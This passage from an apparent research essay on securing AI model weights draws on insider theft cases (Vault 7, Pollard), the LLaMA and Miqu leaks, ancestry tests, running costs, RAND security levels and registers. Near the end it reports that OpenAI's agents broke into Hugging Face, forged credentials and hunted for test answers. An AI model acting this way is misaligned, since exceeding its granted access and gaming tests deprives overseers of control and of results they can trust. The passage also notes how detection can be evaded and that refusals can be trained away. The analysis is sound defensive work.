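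The CIA noticed, warned him, and took administrator rights away from all the developers. But Schulte had already opened an administrator session on one of the servers, and nobody closed it. On 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, he used the session to restore his powers, break into the backups and copy the center's entire archive of tools. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files that recorded activity on the machines. He sent the archive to WikiLeaks from his home computer and wiped the computer's drives on 5 May.

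On 7 March 2017, ten and a half months after the theft, WikiLeaks began publishing the material under the name Vault 7. The CIA set up a task force, which reported that October. Its report became public in 2020 after prosecutors used it as trial evidence and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, obtained a redacted copy from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

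The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates that an employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data from one of the agency's networks. The CIA had a much vaguer idea of its loss than the operators of a plutonium plant with a 1% measurement error, who know roughly how much material might be missing. According to the report, the network had no "user activity monitoring", meaning software that records what each person does on a system. Users shared administrator passwords, the controls on removable drives did not work, and old data stayed available to everyone indefinitely. The network nevertheless met all the agency's requirements at the time.

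To work out what Schulte had taken, the task force studied what WikiLeaks published. WikiLeaks had released old versions of the tools, although a folder called Gold held newer ones that would have been easier to use. The task force inferred, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have Gold. It added that Gold was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export. If that size was an obstacle, the estimate of 34 terabytes looks much too high.

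The task force wrote that if Schulte had given the files to a hostile state that kept them secret, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It said the same would be true of the vast majority of data on the CIA's specialised systems outside its main office network. The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks, much as Luch learned of Smirnov's from the police at Podolsk station. The uranium in Smirnov's bag was the stolen material itself, so the police could take it back, but by the time the CIA knew about Vault 7, anyone in the world could download it.

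People disagree about how much harm followed. The Justice Department says the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and put its staff directly at risk. At Schulte's trial, a former CIA deputy director called it a "digital Pearl Harbor". Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) judged the leaks largely inconsequential because most of the files were manuals for old hacking tools.

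Even an old manual can do damage by exposing past operations. The security firm Symantec had been tracking a hacking group since 2011 and used the leak to connect it to the CIA, as Salon's *The CIA's cyber intelligence unit had terrible cybersecurity, inquiry finds* (2020) recounts. At Schulte's sentencing in February 2024, Judge Jesse Furman said, "We will likely never know the full extent of the damage", according to Newsday. The 40-year sentence also covers unrelated crimes involving images of child sexual abuse. In July 2025 Furman refused to suspend a forfeiture order while Schulte appealed, Inner City Press reported.

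### What a log can do that a count cannot

Even when a theft leaves the stock unchanged, a custodian can record who handled it. Such records helped the Navy catch another of its own spies the same year the FBI arrested Walker.

Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst, sold secrets to Israel from 1984. Three times a week he used a courier pass to carry documents out of his office in a briefcase. His Israeli handlers copied the "accountable" documents, the ones that somebody might ask to see, so that he could return the originals. They didn't copy the rest, since he could leave those with them. Because he returned the inventoried documents, the inventory showed nothing wrong.

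In September 1985 Pollard's commanding officer learned that some of his computer searches had nothing to do with his job. The next month a colleague reported that Pollard seemed to have walked out with classified papers. A computer check then showed that he had acquired a huge number of documents about the Middle East, but a secret search of his office found none of them. Investigators stopped him on 18 November as he tried to leave with a satchel full of documents.

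The computer records worked against Pollard because he was reading things he had no reason to read. Such records would have been much less useful against Walker, whose job was to handle keys. Even a perfect log of the safe would have shown him opening it for what looked like routine work, but not whether he was carrying a camera.

Schulte's theft was more like Pollard's. An employee who has just lost his administrator rights has no ordinary reason to copy every backup in an evening administrator session. The CIA task force thought that proper monitoring "could have deterred, detected, and possibly prevented the theft", which seems about right, since his managers had already caught him abusing his powers that month.

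The network did keep some logs, but Schulte deleted hundreds of them. He was an administrator, and administrators could alter the machines that stored them. The usual remedy is to send each entry, as the system writes it, to a separate machine run by other people. Custody accounting becomes useful again here, because log entries can be numbered like gold bars, and if somebody deletes entry 17 from the working system, the separate copy still has it. A thief would then have to tamper with both machines or recruit someone who runs the other one. Shared passwords undermine even a protected log, because an entry made under a password that ten people know could belong to any of them.

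Somebody also has to read the log. The Navy had the record of Pollard's searches for months before his commander looked into them, and by then Pollard had been taking documents out for more than a year. The same conditions apply to the logging duties for model weights discussed below with registers and export licences.

### How far the likeness to weights goes

For a custodian, Schulte's theft resembles a theft of model weights, because an employee copied files and left the originals in place. A two-terabyte model would also fall within the CIA's estimate of how much he took. He copied the tools from backups, so a developer would have to guard its backups of the weights as carefully as the copies on its busiest servers.

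The cases differ in what can be done once the theft is known. When the US learned about Walker, it could change the keys and bring in new machines, which protected future messages but not the ones the Soviets had already taped. When a hacking tool becomes public, software makers can fix the weakness it exploits, and security firms can look for its traces. An AI developer has no such remedy for stolen weights. It can train a better model, but the stolen one still works as well as before, and publishing the weights only lets more people use it. Late discovery gives the thief more time to run the model, but even prompt discovery would not make the copy useless.

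The largest difference between these thefts and a theft of model weights is the need for chips. Many hacking tools run on an ordinary computer, so a person who has the file has nearly everything he needs. A thief with a large model's weights also needs enough chips to hold and run the model, at least eight in the two-terabyte example.

Walker's keys are the closer parallel to model weights here, because they were useless without a cipher machine, as weights are without chips. The Soviets very probably got a KW-7 cipher machine from the captured ship *Pueblo*. The Americans knew that machine was gone but kept trusting the keys, though counting them could not show whether they had been copied. An AI developer whose weights have leaked would have to rely on governments to keep count of the chips. Chips are harder to keep from a thief than the KW-7 was, because companies buy and sell them in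 large numbers.

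## LLaMA and Miqu: weights that got out, and what it takes to run a copy

Meta and the French company Mistral have both had model weights leak publicly. Each had shared copies with outsiders, and the leaks came from those copies rather than from the companies' own servers. The two cases show how a developer learns that its weights have leaked and how little it can do afterward. They also show what hardware a thief would need to run a stolen model, because strangers were running the leaked files within days.

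### LLaMA, 2023

In late February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models. They ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (weights), according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta gave the weights to researchers, government officials and members of civil society groups whose applications it approved, rather than releasing LLaMA as a public chatbot. Each recipient then had the complete files on a machine that Meta did not control.

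On 3 March, about a week after applications opened, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time that a major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public. Meta did not need to check its records to discover the leak, because anyone could see the link. A Meta spokesperson did not deny the leak when Vice asked about it and, as Boughedda reported for Investing.com, restated the company's aim of sharing advanced models with researchers who could help evaluate and improve them.

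Meta could have used a list of approved recipients to identify who had the opportunity to leak LLaMA, but not who leaked it. If Meta had sent everyone the same files, it could not have identified the leaker from the leaked copy either.

The link led to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which everybody who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. No central server holds the file, so nobody can switch the sharing off. A developer can ask websites to remove links, which makes the files harder to find, but people who already have the files keep them. The weights also run without any connection to the developer, so Meta could forbid someone to use LLaMA but had no technical way to stop them.

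### Miqu, 2024

In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan, and people soon began testing it and arguing about where it came from. Some suspected that Mistral, which often released models without notice, had leaked it on purpose. Others suspected an employee or a customer, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model. To start working quickly with a few selected customers, Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had published in 2023 for anyone to download. Mensch added that the leaked version was watermarked and quantised. Quantising stores each weight in fewer bits, which makes the file smaller and the weights less precise.

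Storing Miqu's weights as coarser numbers did little harm to its performance. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, in most early tests. In one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4. A thief who takes the compressed version of a model therefore has less data to move and may lose little performance.

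Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, but did not try to get the files back. He made the suggestion on the files' page on Hugging Face, a website where people publish models. Commenters in that discussion, *Might consider attribution*, asked him to publish the full-precision weights too, and one guessed that the uploader had only the compressed ones.

Mistral knew within days of the public stir that a customer's employee was responsible, though Mensch didn't say how. The watermark may have helped. If a developer puts a different mark in each customer's copy, it can tell whose copy leaked. The Meta and Mistral leaks were easy to notice because the people responsible wanted to give the models away and posted them publicly. Someone who sold the weights to one buyer would have no reason to post them, so the developer might not find out.

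### Tracing a copy to its source

A developer that finds a suspicious model can try to establish whether it descends from one of its own. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies, because a model's hash changes when it is quantised or fine-tuned (trained a little further on new data).

A watermark is a mark that the developer deliberately puts into the model. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) contrasts this with fingerprinting, in which the developer leaves the model unchanged and looks for questions whose answers already distinguish it from other models. Other researchers also call planted marks fingerprints. A common planted mark is a secret phrase that the developer has trained the model to answer with a particular reply.

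*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports that evidence from planted replies can disappear when it depends on exact answers and someone fine-tunes or quantises the model, merges it with another, or adds standing instructions to every prompt. The paper proposes a method that identifies the owner from the rough meaning of the answers instead, and in its experiments the mark survived such changes. The method's inventors ran those tests themselves, though, and an opponent who knows how it works may be better at removing the mark.

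Researchers have also devised tests that need no planted mark. The one in Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, requires only that the tester can send prompts to the suspect model. It has four steps:

1. Send the same random prompts to the suspect and to its supposed parent, and record the next token (a word or part of a word) that each produces.
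2. Work out how often the two agree.
3. Work out how often the suspect agrees with each of a set of control models that are not its ancestors.
4. Declare the suspect a descendant only if it agrees with the parent more often than with any control, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain.

The team tested this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, each with at most 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found 80 to 90% of the true descendants. Using more prompts found more descendants but also produced more false alarms, because the test began to detect similarities between models that had only been trained on similar data. The results also depended heavily on the choice of controls. When the team used only four random controls on its more varied set of models, fewer than one in ten of the identified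 parents were correct.

A developer looking for its own stolen model would test for one parent, and in that version of the test nearly every accusation was correct. But 383 of the 531 models in the larger benchmark were descendants, while a developer scanning the internet would be testing almost entirely unrelated models. Even with a low false alarm rate, false alarms would then outnumber thefts. The team also assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test, which a thief might do.

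*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose false-alarm rate can be set exactly. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and a model retains data from late in training slightly better than early data. The developer has a record of the order, so it can measure how probable the suspect model makes each training example and check whether the later ones score higher.

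If the suspect model is unrelated, the order has no bearing on it, and any correlation is due to chance. Over *n* examples, chance correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, which is 0.001 for a million examples. A correlation of 0.01 would be too small to notice in a handful of examples, but over a million it is ten standard deviations from zero. Most of the correlations the team found were between 0.001 and 0.1.

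They tested about 40 fine-tuned descendants of two open model families, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the odds of an unrelated model producing a result that strong were at most one in 100 million. Fine-tuning weakened the evidence most in three small models, but it also damaged them. Their error at predicting ordinary text, normally about 3 on the scale the team used, rose to between 4.5 and 5.6. In those cases, retraining a stolen model would have let someone escape the test, but it would also have made the model worse.

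The test also showed that a developer's records of its own models can be wrong. Researchers often use a model called pythia-2.8b-deduped, and its documentation states that its developer trained it on data with the duplicates removed. But the training order matched the data with the duplicates left in, and the odds against coincidence were about 10⁶⁰ to one.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare the weights themselves. They multiply together matrices inside each block of the model, remove the part that all trained models of this design share, and measure how alike the remainders are. A score near 1 means common ancestry and a score near 0 means none. They compared Llama 2 with three known descendants and seven models of the same shape that other groups had trained from scratch:

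| Model compared with Llama 2 | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat version | 0.995 |
| Vicuna | 0.996 |
| CodeLlama, after long further training | 0.336 |
| Seven unrelated models | below 0.001 |

Heavy retraining weakens the evidence, as CodeLlama's lower score shows, although 0.336 is still far from the scores of the unrelated models. The score also held up against a thief shuffling the model's internal units, which makes the weights look different without changing what they compute. Reliably suppressing the score in a small test model reduced that model's usefulness by about 12%.

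The method is more limited than the clean separation suggests. Its statistical guarantee depends on how many unrelated models the tester has for comparison. With seven, the tester can guarantee only that the chance of a false accusation is at most one in eight. The method works only on models of the same dimensions, and it can't tell which of two related models came first.

Ancestry tests can identify the model a leaked copy came from, but not who leaked it. This test would probably have correctly traced Miqu to Llama 2, which Mistral had started from. But anyone could download Llama 2, so the result would not have helped Mistral work out which customer was responsible. A leaked copy can reveal its source only if it differs from the other copies, and the copies on a developer's own servers are normally identical.

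All these methods also miss distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model behaves like the original but has none of its weights, and in Thakur and Khoury's test distilled models scored about 0.002.

The larger difficulty is that an investigator needs a suspect model to examine. Thakur and Khoury need its weights, and the team led by Nikolić needs to be able to send it prompts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried using only text. With small models, and with copies of the developer's model retrained on reshuffled data, 320 tokens were enough to identify the source. The evidence faded after the stolen model was fine-tuned on additional data equal to about 1% of the original amount. A thief who uses a copy to flood social media might therefore leave text to test, but one who uses it on a private network would not.

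### The record of confirmed thefts

No confirmed theft of a leading developer's most advanced weights seems to have become public by mid-October 2026. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes, but the exposed code did not include model weights. That April, people used Anthropic's Claude Mythos model without permission through a contractor's access, according to Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, but they ran the model where it was and did not take a copy.

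The closest case to an insider theft came to light in October. US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room*, 2026). The charge is unproven, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

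According to the complaint, the device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded the engineer near the room almost a dozen times in a month, though he had no legitimate reason to be there. The company then put a camera in the room, which filmed him looking behind the television. Someone who copies a file leaves no object for investigators to find and has no reason to return to check on one.

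OpenAI confirmed the bugging publicly, which suggests that a developer might also admit a theft of weights that it had discovered, but is not evidence about undiscovered thefts. In 2024 a security official at one AI laboratory was reassured because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's own. The Washington Times (2024) reported this third-hand from Edouard Harris of the US firm Gladstone AI, who had heard it from an insider. Harris's team was baffled that a laboratory would expect spies to reveal what they had stolen.

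The absence of reported thefts is reassuring only to the extent that thefts usually become public. Suppose a developer believes there was a one-in-five chance that someone stole its weights last year. If 95% of such thefts became public within the year, hearing nothing would reduce that chance to about 1%. If only 10% did, hearing nothing would reduce it to about 18%.

If a leaker publishes stolen weights, the chance that the theft becomes known is realistically about 95%, as LLaMA and Miqu both surfaced quickly. The absence of reports is therefore good evidence that nobody has posted a leading company's current model on a file-sharing network. If a state keeps its copy secret, the chance may be below 10%. The CIA's investigators recognised the difficulty of detecting such a theft in the Vault 7 case.

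### What a copy needs to run

Running a stolen model takes the same hardware as running a published one of the same size, so users of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, have already found out what a thief would need. The day after the LLaMA leak, one user reported running the 7-billion-parameter version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023). That would fit on a single 24-gigabyte gaming card of the time. The weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the rest was presumably working memory and other overhead.

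The weights of a much larger model, with 1.05 trillion parameters, take up 1.05 terabytes at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter. Holding them in memory requires 14 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 525 gigabytes and require 7 chips.

Running a copy also takes working memory, in addition to the memory that holds the weights. While a model is answering, its chips store intermediate results for every token in the conversation to avoid recalculating them. Suppose the model has 60 layers, or successive stages of arithmetic, and each layer stores two lists of 1,024 numbers for each token, at two bytes a number. Each token then takes 60 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 0.25 megabytes. A conversation of 10,000 tokens, roughly 7,500 words, needs 2.5 gigabytes. A session spent working through a large body of code might reach 100,000 tokens and need 25 gigabytes.

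Whatever memory the weights leave free sets a ceiling on how many conversations can go on at once:

| Bits per weight | Chips | Memory left over | Conversations of 10,000 tokens | Conversations of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 35 GB | 14 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 115 GB | 46 | 4 |
| 8 | 14 | 70 GB | 28 | 2 |
| 8 | 16 | 230 GB | 92 | 9 |

Servers commonly hold eight such chips, so the rows for 8 and 16 chips are the practical ones. The figures depend on the assumed design, and some models store several times less for each token. The figures also cover only memory, so 46 people can connect but will wait for their answers if the chips can't do the arithmetic fast enough.

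Rental prices vary, but at an assumed $3 an hour per chip, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or about $4,000 a week and $210,000 a year if it runs continuously.

Fewer than seven chips can be enough. A chip with 250 gigabytes of memory holds as much as three 80-gigabyte chips, so three of the larger chips would hold the 4-bit version. A thief who accepts slow answers can keep part of the model in the server's ordinary memory. The thief could also compress the weights below 4 bits, though quality drops further as the compression increases.

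### One server, or thousands of chips

Eight chips are enough for a small group to put a few dozen questions at a time to a model, or run a few long tasks. The group could look for weaknesses in a company's software or get advice on making a weapon. For some of these requests, it would first have to train away the model's refusals. With a model this large, that training may briefly take more chips than running the model.

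Companies already do serious security work with downloaded weights. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to respond after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Attackers can download the same model. The danger from a small group with a stolen model therefore depends on how far that model surpasses the ones anyone can get for free.

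Other uses need far more hardware. Running a thousand copies at once as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, would take 250 servers, or 2,000 chips, if each copy had 100,000 tokens to keep track of and each server ran four copies. Serving a million people at once in conversations of 10,000 tokens would take about 174,000 chips on the same assumptions. Training a better model with the help of the stolen one also takes many chips, as does most of the experimenting that leads up to it.

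A thief with one server could therefore do damage but couldn't replace the developer. The buyers who could get the most from stolen weights are states and rival companies that already have large data centres, and they are also the least likely to reveal that they have a copy. A limit on chips would restrict what they could do with it, but would do much less to restrict a group that rents eight chips for a week, unless the threshold were low enough to cover a rental that small.

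## Registers and export licences: rules that treat weights as countable

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, but a developer would rather prevent the theft, and to do that it has to know where its own copies are. Some rules now require developers to list the machines that hold their weights. For a few months in 2025, US companies also expected to need a licence before sending certain weights abroad. Both kinds of rule treat weights somewhat like physical stock that can be counted.

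### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and estimated which attackers could manage each method. They also described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with the measures a developer would need to stop increasingly capable attackers.

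| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where copies may be | Who may reach them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mostly in commercial data centres | Relevant groups of employees, with a log of which account opened the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Only on servers, never on laptops | Relevant employees, including the whole development team |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | In a few centrally managed locations | At most 20 people may make copies, and 50 may work on the weights directly in an isolated network |
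| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Only in protected setups, physically separate from other systems | No outside companies, and no one or two employees without further approval |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | On a network cut off from the outside world, or inside sealed devices that cannot output the weights | Nobody alone |

A developer at SL2 may still have "multiple untracked copies" on its internal network, for instance because researchers copied the weights to another server for their work. It must either block copies that break its security rules or search for them regularly. RAND leaves insider threats out of SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

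Something like custody accounting begins at SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders. Employees can no longer make an extra copy for convenience. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, fix the number of copies beforehand and record what happens. Most staff work through software that doesn't give them the weights. Such software is harder to build than it sounds, because even a program that reads out a single weight would let an employee collect them all by running it repeatedly. RAND also allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights if the system caps how much data comes out, an idea discussed below.

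The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's limits of 20, 50 and 100 people are therefore a compromise between expert judgments, not measurements.

At SL4 and above, third parties never receive the weights. Under that policy, Meta could not have sent LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral could not have given early customers the model that leaked as Miqu. In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

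### Building on the levels

In a later RAND study of who might enforce such measures, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven US security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and sketched four approaches for AI. In the strictest, Congress would create a regulator, and developers would register their high-risk models with it. Developers would also submit security plans and accept audits, in-person inspections and government attempts to break in, and the regulator could suspend a company's operations. Mitch and colleagues expect this approach to provide the most security and burden the industry most. In a milder approach, the industry would certify its own members and publish a list of those that pass.

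Both versions would list models or companies, not copies. An inspector could still learn a good deal from the developer's own systems, such as whether 20 people or 2,000 can copy a model. He could then tell if the model would be easy to steal without having to find a stolen copy.

Weights are also easier to list than the know-how behind AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to that know-how and finds 44 attack methods. An insight can sit in code, messages and people's heads, and an employee can pass it on in a short conversation. The paper therefore recommends dividing the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. A register of files would do little to protect this kind of knowledge.

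Some developers use RAND's scale or something close to it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommends levels from SL2 to SL4 as targets, depending on what a model can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had its own scale. When the company applied its stricter security standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning those with access to the systems that process the weights, from the standard's scope. A register of copies and a short access list would mainly concern these people.

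### The European register and the American laws

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a vault's inventory. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its security chapter is for makers of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting explain that they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years.

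According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the code calls for each company to keep a "secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". Companies must also prevent unauthorised copying of weights to devices they do not administer. They must protect the weights in transport, at rest and in temporary storage, admit only required staff to the data centres, and inspect the sites for unauthorised people or equipment.

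The register is internal, so the company both writes and checks it. Signatories report their security measures to the EU's AI Office, but no outside inspector routinely recounts the copies the way the IAEA recounts nuclear material.

The code's drafters reasonably wanted records in advance because, by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or lost. The CIA had this problem after the Vault 7 leak, when it had to estimate its loss from what WikiLeaks published.

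American states have asked for less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a document that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not require a register or a limit on copies.

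Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an insider sold a copy to a foreign government and nobody was hurt, that provision would not require the developer to tell California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

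After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI listed "further controlling access to model weights" among its new safeguards in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but that summary gives no number of people or copies. The company also quarantined the weights of the internal model that had led the attack, which OpenAI (2026) had described in a 28 July update as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access. None of these steps deletes a model, so someone still has to guard the files.

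### Auditing a register

Suppose a developer's register lists 40 stored copies of a model. An auditor goes to each machine, recalculates the file's hash and compares it with the recorded one.

| What happened | What the audit shows |
|---|---|
| Someone deleted a listed copy or moved it to another machine | An entry with no file |
| Someone altered a listed copy | A hash that does not match |
| A researcher left an unlisted copy on a company server | Nothing, unless the auditor also searches machines that are not on the list |
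| An insider compressed an unlisted copy and left it on a company server | Nothing, and a search for matching hashes misses it too |
| An insider sent a copy home | Nothing |

The audit tests whether the list is correct but not whether it is complete, the same weakness that Iraq exposed in nuclear accounting. Because weights are large, a developer can do something about the middle rows by searching its network for unexplained files of several hundred gigabytes. The search would probably find the compressed copy as well, but it covers only machines that the company administers.

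RAND treats "additional (less secure) copies" of sensitive data as a separate attack route. A thief could steal a forgotten copy from a test server without getting past the security around the main one. The register can't detect theft, but staff who check it against the network will find and remove such copies.

Copies in the working memory of chips are harder to list than stored files. A developer that served a model on 100,000 chips, with one copy for each group of eight, would have 12,500 copies in memory at once. If each group reloaded the weights once a week, the developer would make 650,000 such copies a year, and software would have to record them. If the software missed one load in 10,000, the register would have 65 unexplained discrepancies a year without any theft. Staff would learn to expect them, as the Department of Energy came to accept missing plutonium at Savannah River, and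 could mistake a real theft for another recording error.

RAND's limits on copies and the EU register mainly cover stored files, which keeps the list short enough to check. The most heavily used copies therefore need other protection.

A register can also contain false entries. On 13 July 2026, during the Hugging Face incident, agents obtained the signing key of a server that supplied software packages inside OpenAI, and forged administrator credentials for it. OpenAI says the security alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July. An internal team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised communication in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what it meant.

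The agents were looking for test answers, not weights. Still, six days would be long enough to send a two-terabyte model over a one-gigabit link about thirty times, and anyone with forged credentials for the machines that hold weights would appear in the log as an administrator. RAND's remedy at SL4 is to send the logs through a one-way hardware link to a separate network, where nobody on the working network can edit them. That protects entries once they are written, but it doesn't show whether the named administrator was really at the keyboard.

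### Proving that a copy is gone

Under the EU code, a developer must keep protecting a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Publication is easy to verify, but to prove deletion the developer would have to show that no copy exists anywhere.

For a single device, computer scientists can get surprisingly close to a proof. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, devised a method for small devices such as sensors. It rests on the fact that storage which is full of new data has no room for the old:

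1. The inspector cuts the device off from every other machine and works out how much it can store.
2. She sends it random numbers until all of its storage should be full. Random data can't be compressed to save space.
3. She then sends a short secret key and asks for a fingerprint of everything stored, calculated with that key.
4. She does the same calculation on her own copy of the random numbers and compares the results.

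The key is sent last because a device that had it earlier could calculate the fingerprint as the random numbers arrived, without storing them. A device that secretly keeps 100 bits of its old contents has no room for 100 bits of the random numbers and has to guess them, so its chance of passing is about one in 2¹⁰⁰, or one in 10³⁰. A two-terabyte model has 16 trillion bits, so a device that passes has kept essentially none of it.

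Scaling this up from a sensor to an AI server mainly takes more time. A server with eight 250-gigabyte chips and another 30 terabytes in drives and ordinary memory can hold 32 terabytes. Filling it at ten gigabits per second takes about seven hours.

But the inspector has to know the device's true capacity. Solid-state drives contain spare space, often around 7% of the drive, that their own software manages and ordinary commands don't reach. On 30 terabytes that is 2.1 terabytes, enough to hide the whole model. She would need the manufacturer's help, or she could destroy the drives. A hidden network link could also defeat the method, since the device could send the random numbers elsewhere and fetch them back when asked.

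Even a perfect test result covers only one device at one moment. If an employee copied the file to a laptop on Monday, the server will still pass on Tuesday. John Walker photographed the Navy's key cards before destroying them on schedule. To extend the proof to every copy, the inspector would have to test every device that might hold one, and she has no list of those devices.

The method is more useful where two parties already agree on which machines matter. A developer that lets a customer run its model on the customer's own servers could ask for proof of erasure when the contract ends. The developer would learn that the weights were gone from those servers, but not whether one of the customer's employees had copied them earlier, as happened with Miqu.

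### What a short list is still good for

Defenders of registers can reply that they never promised to find stolen copies. If only 20 people can copy the weights, and the system logs each copy they make, an investigator who hears of a theft has 20 names to start with instead of a thousand.

The contents of the stolen file may shorten the list further. Developers save many slightly different versions of a model while they train and adjust it. If a leaked file matches a version that existed for only eight weeks on two research machines, the register would identify those machines and the log would show who had accessed them. This works only if the file is an exact or lightly changed copy and the developer keeps old entries.

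A register also helps security staff detect rule-breaking. If every copy of the weights needs approval, an unlisted copy means that somebody broke a rule, and staff can ask who, whereas a stray file is normal in a company where researchers copy freely. RAND also suggests planting a fake copy on a poorly protected server that no employee has any reason to open, so that any access to the copy raises an alarm, though it acknowledges that many experts think such traps don't work.

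RAND also wants employees to know that the company monitors access to the weights, so that the monitoring deters theft. The deterrent effect depends on how likely a theft is to be discovered and how likely investigators are then to identify the thief. Suppose a short access list and good logs raise the chance of identification from 5% to 50%. If someone posts the weights publicly, the theft is about 95% likely to be discovered, so the overall risk of being caught rises from about 5% to 48%. If someone sells them to a state that keeps its copy secret, the theft has perhaps a 10% chance of being discovered, so the risk rises from 0.5% to 5% and the thief will still probably escape.

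Colleagues may notice an employee who steals weights before any stolen file surfaces. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of convicted employees who had taken data. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes before the arrest. That figure excludes employees who were never suspected.

Shortening the list has a drawback, because it shows an outsider whom to approach. RAND explains that a recruiter need not say who he works for. He can pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive, or offer a scheme that supposedly slows AI progress to one who fears it is too rapid. He can also threaten the employee's family, as the Northern Bank robbers did with the managers' families. At SL5, RAND recommends physical protection for people who handle sensitive material, which is easier to provide for 20 people than for 2,000.

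On balance, the reply works for leaks and careless copies but is weak against a patient buyer. A developer should still keep a register, because it costs little compared with the other measures at SL3 and without one nobody could tell whether the limit on copies was being obeyed.

### Licences for weights that cross a border

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control weights as exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which is best known for limiting chip sales but also required a licence to send certain weights abroad. The requirement covered closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Companies based in the US and certain allied countries were exempt for some transfers.

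The bureau did not control published weights, or closed models less capable than the best open ones. That made sense, since a licence cannot stop a foreign buyer from downloading an open model.

Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May the bureau, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it. No company ever had to obtain a licence for weights under the rule. The bureau formally rescinded the framework in November 2026, in a rule whose chip provisions are discussed below.

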